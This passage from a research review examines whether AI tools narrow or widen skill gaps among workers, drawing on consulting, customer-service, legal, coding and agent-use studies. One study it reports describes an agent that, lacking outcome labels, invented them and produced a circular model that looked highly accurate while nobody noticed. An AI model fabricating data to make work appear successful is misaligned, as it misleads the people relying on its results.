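AI users also argued for their answers better. Graders who did not know the correct answer scored their recommendations 18% to 25% higher than the control group's for coherence and persuasiveness. Even wrong recommendations were more convincing when GPT-4 had helped to write them, so a client who judged the advice by how well it read would have preferred the group that was wrong more often.

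The 19 points come from a single case that the researchers designed to defeat GPT-4, so they don't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. A newer model's answer might well reflect what the interviews imply. The support tool was safer in one respect, because it made no suggestion when it had too few examples of a topic, while GPT-4 gave the consultants an answer regardless.

### Early trials in writing and law

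In an online experiment, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave some of 444 college-educated professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, quality rose by about 0.45 standard deviations, the time taken fell by about 0.83 standard deviations, and those who had written worse without AI gained more. A larger gain for weaker writers does not show whether the best writers improved.

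In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 60 law students in the summer of 2023. After several hours of training, the students drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo. GPT-4's average effect on quality was small, ranging from a loss of 0.07 points to a gain of 0.24 on a 4.0 scale. On the tasks where it helped, the weakest students gained the most.

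The students also finished 12% to 32% faster, depending on the task, but Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 saved roughly the same amount of time whether a student was usually fast or slow. This is the closest thing to a fixed boost in any of these trials. Equal time savings can widen the gap in how much people produce, even when AI narrows the gap in quality. Suppose one student needs 60 minutes for a memo, another needs 120, and AI saves each of them 20. The fast student goes from 1 memo an hour to 1.5, and the slow one from 0.5 to 0.6, so the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.9 memos an hour.

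An earlier study of law school exams by two of the same researchers found that GPT-4 helped the weakest students enormously but made the best ones do worse, according to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The researchers acknowledged limitations in its method, and the later trial was meant to be more rigorous. Still, the earlier study is one of the few cases in which top performers clearly did worse with AI on a task where it helped others.

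### More and less educated people on the same task

All of these trials compare people who are fairly similar. BCG accepts about 1% of applicants, and even its lower half would count as highly skilled almost anywhere else. Firms have already sorted people by education, so a trial inside one firm can't show much about the gap between people with and without a degree.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* avoids this by studying people outside firms. Its 1,174 participants were adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. All had finished high school. The more educated group had completed more than half of a further degree, while the less educated group had completed less than half or had never started one. Everyone received the same email from an imaginary boss and had to work out from several sources what was going wrong in a business, then write a reply that explained the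 problem and proposed a solution. The task needed no specialist knowledge, and people could earn more by doing it better.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher than the less educated group. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the lead was 0.139 SD. This is better evidence of compression than the BCG experiment because the groups were defined by education, not by an earlier score. Both groups improved with AI, and the gap narrowed because the less educated group gained more.

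Here the AI supplied general abilities that people usually build through education, such as reasoning from several sources and writing a clear reply, rather than skills learned from the best performers at this task. The less educated participants were weaker in these abilities, so they gained more. Both groups got a lot of help from the assistant, but a small gap remained. The chat records suggest this was because the more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better.

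Immediately after sending their reply, participants lost the assistant and answered more questions about the same business. They had to name the root cause of the problem and recall some facts. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had not, and the more educated showed a small gain that could be chance. This suggests that people had not simply passed the work to the AI, because then they should have done worse than those who had worked the problem out for themselves. Among people who had used AI, the more educated led by 0.200 SD, a wider gap than when they had the assistant.

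How people worked seems to have mattered. Those who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task regardless of their own effort. On the questions without AI, heavy users did much better only if they had also worked hard on the task. People chose how much effort to make, so the hard workers may have been more able or more interested to begin with. The questions also came minutes later and concerned the same business, so they tested whether people had understood the answer they sent, not whether they could solve a new problem alone.

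## Why experts sometimes gain more: directing and checking AI

The customer-support tool suggested replies to questions that customers had already asked, and the agent read each suggestion before sending anything. Much other work leaves more to the person, who has to decide what is worth doing, describe the desired result, notice the AI's mistakes and find a way forward when it gets stuck. People who know the task should be better at all of this. *Returns to expertise* are the extra benefit from AI that comes with knowing the task better. They work against compression, which happens when experts gain less from AI because they already do the task well.

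### Where expertise enters

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python, a programming language, but knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce. By the study's definition she is an expert at that task. With some invented details, her knowledge enters at four points:

1. She chooses the problem. She knows which mismatches between the ledger and the bank statement cost her a day every month and which ones don't matter.
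2. She specifies the result. She tells the AI that a payment sent on 31 March belongs to March even if the bank clears it on 2 April.
3. She spots errors. The March total looks too low to her, while a beginner would see only a tidy table.
4. She helps the AI recover. She can point to the three payments that the script matched wrongly, while a beginner can only ask it to try again.

She doesn't need to read code for any of this.

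### Choosing which advice to follow

Choosing what to do seems to have made the difference in a trial in Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024) gave about half of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser they could message on WhatsApp. The other half got business guides, which almost nobody used. Owners could ask the adviser about anything from raising chickens to bankruptcy, and it usually answered with three to five suggestions.

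On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue and profit. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that the adviser made owners who had been doing worse before the trial do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing better may have gained over 15%. The harm is better established than the gain, because in the working paper the confidence interval for the weaker owners lay entirely below zero, while the interval for the stronger owners ran from a loss of 0.02 SD to a gain of 0.38 SD. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers compared each half with control owners who had started at a similar level.

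Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict from an owner's messages whether the owner was in the stronger or weaker half, and it did no better than guessing. Each owner received almost 24 suggestions on average, and the two groups acted on different ones. Weaker owners with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than weaker owners without it. Stronger owners described changes that suited their own business, such as using another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

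Offering discounts is reasonable advice in general but bad for many shops. Suppose a shop buys soap at 40 shillings and sells 100 bars a week at 50, for a profit of 1,000 shillings. If it cuts the price to 45, it has to sell 200 bars to make the same profit. The AI adviser had no information about the shop except what the owner typed, so the owner had to judge whether sales could double.

This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote about their businesses, so it is less certain than the difference in results. Stronger owners may also have had more money to act on good ideas. Still, the trial shows that expertise can matter even when the AI only gives advice, if the person must choose among many suggestions of uneven value.

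### Why it matters more when the AI acts

A Kenyan owner could reject a bad suggestion before acting on it, but a person using an agent often sees a mistake only after the agent has built on it. Suppose a job has ten steps, each depending on the one before, and the request leaves out a detail that matters from the second step on. With an assistant, the person sees the second step before going further and has to redo only that step, while an agent may carry on to the end and leave nine steps to redo. Getting the request right can therefore save much more work with an agent.

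In Claude Code, a prompt led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes to more than 100. Anthropic estimates that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Novices' prompts led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts' prompts.

Most of that gap seems to come from differences in the work done and the model used. After controlling for these and for occupation, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, these increases compound to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, far less than the raw gap.

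How people divide up the work also seems to matter. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a study of 19 developers who used the agent in Cursor, a code editor. Those who handed over a whole task succeeded less often than those who split it into parts. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), which describes the same study, reports that the main obstacle was that the agent lacked knowledge the developers had never written down. A person who knows the project can supply that knowledge, but only if they realise the agent needs it.

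If expertise helps more with agents than with assistants, that difference should appear when programmers switch from assistants to agents, and some evidence fits this. When three companies introduced an AI coding assistant, less experienced developers used it more and gained more, according to MIT Sloan. By contrast, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that more experienced developers using Cursor's agent were more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and that people who planned first accepted more of the agent's output, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. The difference in planning was small, at 1.6 percentage points per standard deviation of experience. Sarkar suggests, as quoted by LeadDev, that agents may shift programming from typing code to instructing and evaluating agents.

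But experienced programmers seem to have gained more even before agents were common. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written Python and applied it to public code up to the end of 2024. Among American developers, using AI for 29% of their code was associated with 6.2% more contributions from senior developers and no significant change among early-career ones, who used AI more. Daniotti and colleagues compared developers with themselves at other times, which removes fixed differences in ability. This doesn't rule out that senior developers turned to AI just as they became busier, and the number of contributions is a poor measure of their quality. This study and the one described by MIT Sloan found opposite patterns for similar tools, so the type of tool can't be the whole explanation.

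A well-known paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers claimed that materials scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, as The Decoder reports, but its figures are not evidence either way. After an internal review, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

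### Expertise and success in Claude Code

The largest dataset on expertise and agents comes from Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the specific task from novice to expert, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. Claude based the ratings on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.

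A model also judged whether users achieved what they set out to do. A session counted as a *verified success* only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions "hit trouble" if they contained clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or user complaints.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
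|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | up to 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Experts' verified success rate is roughly 18 percentage points higher than novices', and about 13 of those points come between novice and intermediate. A working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

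People in software jobs had only a small advantage when using a programming agent. In sessions that produced code, they reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Rates of at least partial success were almost equal, at 89% and 88%. All ten of the largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers slightly outperformed it. Managers may be good at directing an agent, or they may be more likely to say when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success. Non-programmers who choose to use a programming agent are unlikely to be typical of their professions.

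Experts' relative advantage over novices was largest when things went wrong. They were a little over twice as likely as novices to reach verified success overall, and almost four times as likely after trouble. Some of this difference may come from how the study defines trouble. Users who push back on the output are more likely to be counted as having trouble, and experts may push back over details in sessions that are otherwise going well.

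A bigger concern is that the expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript, so a session that goes smoothly could make the user look more expert. Asking Claude to run tests also raises a user's expertise rating, and those tests provide the evidence needed for a verified success. Anthropic checked the classifiers against automatic records and a stronger model, which agreed on most sessions, but a second model could make the same mistake. The problem with tests is smaller for the looser measure of success, which doesn't require test results, yet novices trailed by about 14 points there too.

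The study also has no comparison without AI. Experts succeed more often with Claude, but they would also do so without it. Suppose that without Claude novices would complete 1% of these tasks and experts 25%. Claude would then have added 14 points for novices and 8 for experts, narrowing the gap from 24 points to 18. The data fit a widening gap equally well. They show that expertise still matters when people use an agent, but not that experts gain more from it.

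### Finished work that nobody understood

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) looks closely at how people check an agent's work. In the experiment, 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company thought aloud while they worked with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task taken from a real hiring test for data scientists.

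The agent was told in its instructions that the data did not record who had left. Given only those instructions, it tended to invent the missing information. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as likely to leave, then "predict" that label from hours and meetings. Such a model can be over 90% accurate because it has simply recovered the agent's invented rule, but it provides no information about who will actually leave.

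People who were more involved in the work, rather than leaving it to the agent, tended to complete less of the task (a correlation of −0.59) but understand it better (+0.73). Those who pasted the instructions straight into the agent completed 82% of the required parts on average. The four people who steered the agent closely and reviewed its work critically were all experts, and they completed only 16%. Two designers completed everything but could not explain what they had produced.

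Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity and the others scored 51%, a gap that chance could explain. The graders also skipped any step a participant had not reached, so someone who built very little could avoid losing marks for the hardest part.

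Expertise did little to prevent the central error, a circular prediction. Of the 15 people who got as far as building a model, 11 made this error, including four of the six experts, and none of the 11 noticed. The only two people who noticed or avoided the problem were data scientists. One expert handed the work to several agents at once and ran out of time before reading the result. Two novices had the AI check its own work to make up for what they didn't know. Both finished the whole task, but the checks missed the circular prediction.

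The study had 20 participants, who rated their own expertise and had half an hour for a task that normally takes days, so its results are best read as a description of what can go wrong. The time limit favoured delegation. An expert who had carefully finished 16% of the task in half an hour might have overtaken the others by the end of the day.

People may also understand the work less well because the agent writes it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left the editing to them. The agent helped students finish the first task, but they understood the code less well and were no better prepared to extend it without the agent. An assistant that leaves some of the work to people also keeps them able to check it.

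Experienced programmers seem to know this. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience and surveyed another 99. The developers planned the work, supervised the agent and gave it only a few tasks at a time. They liked agents for simple and repetitive work but found them unsuitable for complex tasks and for the core logic of a business. Programmers may have begun to trust agents with more kinds of work since then.

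### Knowing the subject or knowing the tool

People can give precise instructions and check carefully because they know the subject, but also because they have practice with AI. Anthropic's expertise rating doesn't separate the two. Anand and Idan tried to separate them in their self-study experiment. They found that skill with the model, which they call AI interaction competence, was a better predictor of who gained than grades or prior knowledge.

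Anand and Idan had 179 participants, mostly engineering undergraduates, spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group earned 56% of the available points and the other group earned 48%. Beginners gained more from ChatGPT than advanced students did, but only if they were good at using it.

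A simple aid seemed to replace some of that skill. Beginners who got a list of topics to study in a sensible order scored 45%, compared with 38% for other beginners with ChatGPT, and the list helped the least competent users most. Both results were only weakly significant. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. This suggests that the beginners' problem was knowing what to ask, which subject knowledge would normally help with.

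The study is weaker evidence than its design suggests. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine out of the group with it, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable by the final exam. The paper also describes its measure of competence inconsistently. The list of survey questions includes a self-assessment of competence, but the results section attributes the scores to behaviour. If confident students rated themselves highly, the competence scores that predicted success may partly reflect confidence.

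### Experts who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took expert programmers in METR's trial 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and those projects averaged over a million lines of code. They chose the tasks themselves from real work that needed doing.

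Hardly anyone expected a slowdown. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. People who can't tell whether AI has sped them up will struggle to decide when to use it, even if they know the task very well.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were slower partly because they rejected most of the AI's code. They accepted less than 44% of it and spent 9% of their time cleaning it up, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*.

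Checking an AI's work can take an expert more time than the AI saves. Suppose a change takes an expert 60 minutes by hand, while prompting the AI and checking its answer takes 35. If the expert keeps 44% of the answers and does the rest by hand, the average is 35 + 0.56 × 60, or about 69 minutes. The expert loses time because they already work quickly by hand. A newcomer who needs 120 minutes by hand would save time with the same acceptance rate, averaging about 102 minutes. If the expert could keep 80% of the AI's answers, their average would fall to 47 minutes.

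Every participant was experienced, so the trial can't show whether beginners would have gained on the same projects. It also doesn't show that AI generally slows experts down, because these programmers knew their code unusually well and their projects had very high standards. Only 44% of them had used Cursor, the main tool, before the trial.

### Why the follow-up broke down

METR's second trial also included 47 new programmers and covered more than 800 tasks in all. With AI, the average time per task was 18% lower for the returning programmers and 4% lower for the new ones. METR reports these results as a "speedup" of −18% and −4% because it measures the percentage change in time, so a minus sign means less time. Both confidence intervals include no change, and the interval for the new programmers ran from 15% less time to 9% more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models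 seem to speed developers up, while those of early 2025 slowed experienced ones down.

Programmers' reluctance to work without AI probably kept some of the largest gains out of the trial. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a programmer has two ten-hour tasks, and AI would cut one to nine hours and the other to two. AI would save 9 of the 20 hours, or 45%. If the programmer submits only the first task, the trial records a saving of 10%.

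Other problems arose during the work. Programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they could not say how long either had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, such as more tests or documentation, which completion times don't capture.

Counting output instead of time can also mislead, because programmers can split the same work into more pieces. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which followed more than 100,000 developers, found that AI tools up to and including autonomous agents raised the number of code contributions by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%.

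An outside analysis of METR's data roughly indicates how much the missing tasks could matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and by about 25% for the programmer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and would have shown gains near the top of that range, which raised the overall estimate to about 20%.

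That is still far below what people report about themselves. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean tasks took 67% less time. Respondents were describing newer tools, so some of the difference may be real. But METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group surveyed.

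## Who takes up AI, by skill level

An AI tool changes a worker's output only on the tasks where the worker uses it. Employers usually decide who has access. Workers then decide whether to try the tool, how often to use it and which tasks to use it for. *Uptake* covers these three decisions.

### Access and use

The *effect of access* is the average change among everyone who gets the tool, including people who ignore it. The *effect of use* is the change among people who use the tool because they have access to it. Multiplication links the two:

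effect of access = share who use the tool × effect of use

Suppose a firm gives 100 clerks an AI tool. Only 25 use it, and each answers 8 more letters a day. The average gain across all 100 clerks is 2 letters a day.

The firm can't measure the effect of using the tool by comparing users with non-users, because the users may have been faster to begin with. But if it gave access at random, it can compare all 100 clerks who had access with a group that didn't. Dividing the difference of 2 by the 25% who used the tool gives an effect of 8. This assumes that access changes nothing for the clerks who ignore the tool.

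Differences in how often people use a tool can also narrow the gap between low and high performers. In the Alibaba customer-service trial, the lowest-rated fifth of agents used the tool in 39.3% of chats, and the highest-rated fifth used it in 18.3%. If each use had helped both groups by 10 points, access would have raised results by 3.9 points for the lowest-rated fifth and 1.8 points for the highest-rated fifth. The gap would have narrowed only because the lowest-rated agents used the tool more often.

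### The Alibaba experiment

*Generative AI in Action* describes Alibaba's trial of an AI assistant on Taobao, its main shopping site. The agents in the trial handled refunds, exchanges and delivery charges in chats that lasted about eight minutes, usually two or three at a time. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents, chosen at random. All of them had been in the job for less than a year.

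The assistant ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. At the start of a chat, it showed the agent two short messages, one diagnosing the customer's problem and one proposing a solution. The agent could send these with one click, edit them first or ignore them. Agents sent a suggestion unchanged in 17% of chats and sent an edited one in 4%. About 18% of agents with access never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat.

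On average, access to the assistant cut the time to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. It also raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Dividing that increase by the rate of use gives a 0.184-point effect from using the assistant. This calculation assumes that access affects ratings only through use, which is supported by the finding that agents who had access but never used the assistant got about the same results as the control group.

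The assistant did not change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. It could help an agent understand a request sooner, but the agent still had to follow the company's refund rules.

Agents differed widely, which the averages don't show. The researchers sorted agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. In the table, the effect of use is the estimated change in an agent's rating from using AI in all chats rather than none.

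| Fifth, by earlier rating | Chats in which agents used AI | Effect of access on rating | Effect of use on rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39.3% | +0.81 | +2.14 |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.19 | +0.64 |
| Middle | 21.9% | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −0.02 (could be chance) | −0.13 (could be chance) |
| Highest | 18.3% | −0.28 | −1.51 |

Access also shortened chats by 5.7% for the bottom fifth, but not for the top fifth. The share of the top fifth's customers who returned with the same problem within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points, with no clear change for any other fifth.

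Differences in uptake explain almost none of the narrowing in ratings. Access to AI narrowed the gap between the top and bottom fifths by about 1.1 points. If both groups had used AI in 29% of their chats, halfway between their actual rates, the gap would still have narrowed by about 1.05 points, based on the effects of use in the last column.

But regression to the mean probably exaggerates the differences between fifths. Each agent had only about 37 rated chats in the four weeks used to sort agents into fifths, so luck could easily move an agent's average by 0.3 points. Comparing agents with and without AI in the same fifth would correct for this, but the published regression includes only daily changes common to all agents, with no separate trend for each fifth.

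The results fit that worry. The ratings of top-fifth agents with access to AI fell by 0.16 points, from 4.01 to 3.85. Control agents with unusually high earlier ratings should have slipped a little too, so the estimated harm from AI should be smaller than 0.16, but it is 0.28. For the lowest-rated agents, the estimated gain of 0.81 is as large as the entire rise in ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. This problem doesn't apply to the average effect across all agents or to the finding that lower-rated agents used AI more.

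### Was the best agents' low use sensible?

The researchers think AI disrupted how top agents worked. The assistant speeds up the opening of a chat, the agent then turns to another customer, and the first customer has to wait. Among the top fifth of agents, using AI increased the time away from a chat by 27%, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Replies took 17% longer while the agent was carrying out the solution and 19% longer while checking that it had worked. The share of customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, but the share returning later changed little. A quick return suggests an unfinished conversation more than a wrong solution.

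Several other explanations fit less well. Top and bottom agents had a similar mix of problems and received similarly accurate suggestions, and top agents with AI had no more chats than top agents without it. But the evidence for disruption relies on the same sorting of agents into fifths. Before the trial, customers gave lower ratings when agents spent longer away from their chats, so agents who happened to be attentive that month were more likely to land in the top fifth. Some of them would have become less attentive even without AI.

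If the estimates are right, the top agents' ratings would have fallen by about 0.6 points instead of 0.28 had they used the assistant at the same rate as the bottom fifth. Their ratings would have been higher if they had not used it at all.

It is doubtful that they held back because they had noticed the harm. In an anonymous survey five months later, 61% of agents in the highest performance rank agreed that the suggestions improved the quality of their service, which the tool seems to have made worse, and only 16% disagreed. Agents in the two lowest ranks were more enthusiastic.

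The top fifth of agents used both good and bad suggestions less often than the bottom fifth did, and weren't much choosier between them. Top-fifth agents used AI in 19.7% of chats where the suggestion matched the type of problem they recorded at the end, and in 15.5% of chats where it did not. For the bottom fifth, the figures were 40.4% and 37.0%.

If the harm came from leaving the customer, top agents could also avoid it without using less AI. They could accept the AI's diagnosis, which saved time in every skill quintile, and then stay in the chat. The researchers suggest showing these agents how their results have changed so that they can adjust.

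In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the best customer service agents followed AI suggestions about as often as the others, so even in customer service the most skilled workers are not always reluctant to use AI.

### Office workers at 66 firms

A much broader trial shows how much the effect of using AI depends on how use is defined. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Each firm chose its participants, then gave a random subset of them a version of Microsoft's Copilot built into their email, meeting and word-processing software. The firms handed out the licences between September 2023 and April 2024.

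Workers with access to the tool spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of nearly 12. Regular use cut email time by an estimated 3.6 hours, which implies that access turned about 36% of workers into regular users. In the second half of the six-month trial, 80% of workers with access used the tool at all, and they saved an estimated two hours a week.

Under a stricter definition, the whole saving is divided among fewer people, so the effect per person looks larger. If occasional users also saved some time, 3.6 hours is too high an estimate for regular users. The effect of access doesn't depend on the definition, so it is easier to compare across studies.

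Differences between firms explained about 26% of the variation in how often people used Copilot, while how people had spent their time on email, meetings and documents before the trial explained about 12%. A comparison of skilled workers at one firm with less skilled workers at another could therefore reflect differences between the firms as well as differences in skill.

People used Copilot most often in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, but their total time in meetings did not change. The time savings were in email, yet people who had read more email before the trial used Copilot less, while those who had spent more time in meetings used it more. This doesn't prove that people chose badly, because meeting summaries may be useful without making meetings shorter.

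The trial can't show whether skilled workers used Copilot more. Some firms supplied job titles or departments, but for too few workers to compare groups. Most participants whose jobs are known were in the early or middle part of their careers.

### Programmers

Company records on programmers do allow comparisons by seniority. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the three company trials of GitHub Copilot that MIT Sloan described. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool for code. Microsoft's trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and trials at Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer followed in 2023.

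In all three companies, 30% to 40% of developers never tried the tool during the period studied, even though it was free to them and worked inside software they already had open. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5% within two weeks. Accenture offered training and asked managers to encourage their teams to use the tool, and sign-ups levelled off at a little over 60%.

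By the spring of 2024, 81.6% of Microsoft developers who had joined the company more recently had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of those who had been there longer. That difference is too small to narrow the gap in output between the two groups by much. Across the three trials, using Copilot raised the number of completed code changes by an estimated 26%, with a wide margin of error. If it had helped both Microsoft groups by 26%, access to Copilot would have raised output by about 21% for newer employees and 19% for longer-serving ones. Cui and colleagues also found some evidence that less experienced developers gained more when they used it.

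*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), a study of nearly a million Copilot users, measured the share of suggestions that developers accepted, which is closer to measuring reliance than counting who has tried the tool. This share was higher among the half of developers who were less active on GitHub. However, GitHub activity is a rough measure of experience, since an expert may do most of their work elsewhere.

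Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues confirm in their review that junior developers were especially quick to adopt coding assistants, but heavy use doesn't prove that juniors benefit. The review also describes a 2024 study by Kreitmeir and Raschky in which junior developers did better after losing access to AI. Some juniors may have little choice. According to *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study, AI use has become close to compulsory for interns and junior developers because some teams set deadlines that assume it. By contrast, some experienced programmers in METR's second trial refused to work without AI.

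At Microsoft, by contrast, senior engineers were more likely than junior ones to try a coding agent. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied software engineers who could use Copilot CLI, an agent that runs in a text window. From January to April 2026, the odds of first trying it in a given week were 13% to 14% lower for junior engineers than for mid-level engineers, and about 22% higher for engineers one level above the middle. If 5% of mid-level engineers first tried the agent in a given week, about 4.3% of juniors and 6% of those more senior engineers would do so.

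Colleagues' use of the agent was a far stronger predictor. When over a quarter of an engineer's peers had recently used it, the engineer's odds of trying it were more than three times as high as when none had. In the same example, that would raise the chance of trying it from 5% to about 14%. Engineers may have copied their colleagues, or people who like new tools may tend to work together, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

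Engineers who had used an older version of Copilot heavily had 83% higher odds of trying the agent than those who had never used that version, but 12% to 15% lower odds of using the agent on at least five of the first 14 days. They already had the older version to go back to. Seniority made little difference to who kept using the agent.

Juniors who did use agents seem to have benefited. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks with an agent, either Copilot CLI or Claude Code, with the same engineer's weeks without one. At three days of use a week, mid-level engineers completed 21% more code changes, and the increase was larger for juniors. In this case, low uptake among juniors would hide a narrowing of the output gap between skill levels rather than create one. But engineers may have used agents more in weeks when their work was easier. All three researchers work for Microsoft,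 which sells Copilot.

In a survey of people who had attended an internal event about agents, one developer said the tools suit senior developers, who can break work into pieces and review the results. Skilled people may therefore use assistants less and agents more, but the evidence that senior staff use agents more comes from one company over four months.

### Skill, age, pay and occupation

About half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026, according to *Humans in the Loop* (2026). A national total can't show whether skilled people use AI more than others, and even a breakdown by education or pay wouldn't separate skill from occupation.

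Suppose 70% of office workers and 20% of warehouse workers use AI, whatever their education. If 80% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates work in offices, and the rest work in warehouses, then 60% of graduates and 35% of non-graduates use AI. This 25-point gap comes entirely from the jobs they hold. To tell whether education matters, researchers would have to compare people in the same occupation. To study skill, they would also need a measure of how good each person is at the job.

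"Experience" is similarly ambiguous. At Microsoft, junior engineers were less likely than mid-level ones to try the new agent, but engineers in their first year at the company were slightly more likely to try it than those who had been there for five to 15 years. Both can be true because companies also hire senior people, so a new employee isn't necessarily junior. "New" can mean new to the company, new to the profession or young, and "junior" is a job grade that only partly reflects skill.

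The Alibaba data come closer to isolating skill because all the agents did the same job and were new to it. With age, sex, time in the job and workload held constant, agents with better ratings used the assistant less. Each extra rating point predicted 3.5 percentage points less use. Ten extra years of age predicted about 2 percentage points less, though that link is only weakly significant.

Employers' records also miss some AI use. Surveys of workers find more of it than surveys of firms, and *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* suggests that this is because people start using these tools before their employers have a plan for them. Employees without a company licence may therefore still be using AI, and so may the control group in a trial.

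## Whether a person with AI does better than AI alone

Nearly all the trials so far compare people who have AI with people who don't. These trials don't test the AI alone, so they can't measure how much the person adds to it, which an employer needs to know before deciding whether to pay for both.

In a hypothetical trial, tax advisers answer 70% of questions correctly on their own and 80% with an AI tool. The table shows three scores the AI might get if it answered the same questions alone.

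| Advisers alone | Advisers with AI | AI alone | Advisers with AI, minus the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 60% | +10 points |
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 70% | 80% | 90% | −10 points |

In the first row, the advisers and the AI together reached a score that neither could reach alone. In the second, the advisers could have got the same score by copying every AI answer, so the trial may have measured automation. In the third, AI made the advisers better, but their clients would have done better still with the AI alone. A trial with two groups, or arms, shows the same 10-point gain in all three cases. Researchers need a third arm, in which the AI works alone, to tell the cases apart.

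The last column is *complementarity*, the joint performance of person and AI minus the performance of whichever does better alone. It is never positive under two of the five formulas from earlier. Under replacement, the worker takes the better of the two results, so complementarity is zero. Under pull, the worker ends up between their own level and the AI's, so it is negative.

Some trials compare people working alone with people using AI but don't test AI alone. Such a trial can sometimes show that the combination does worse than the better of the two would alone, but it can never show that the combination does better. On the BCG brand task, consultants were right 84.5% of the time alone and 70.6% of the time with GPT-4. Whatever GPT-4 would have scored by itself, the combination did at least 13.9 percentage points worse than the better of the two alone.

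### Knowing when to defer

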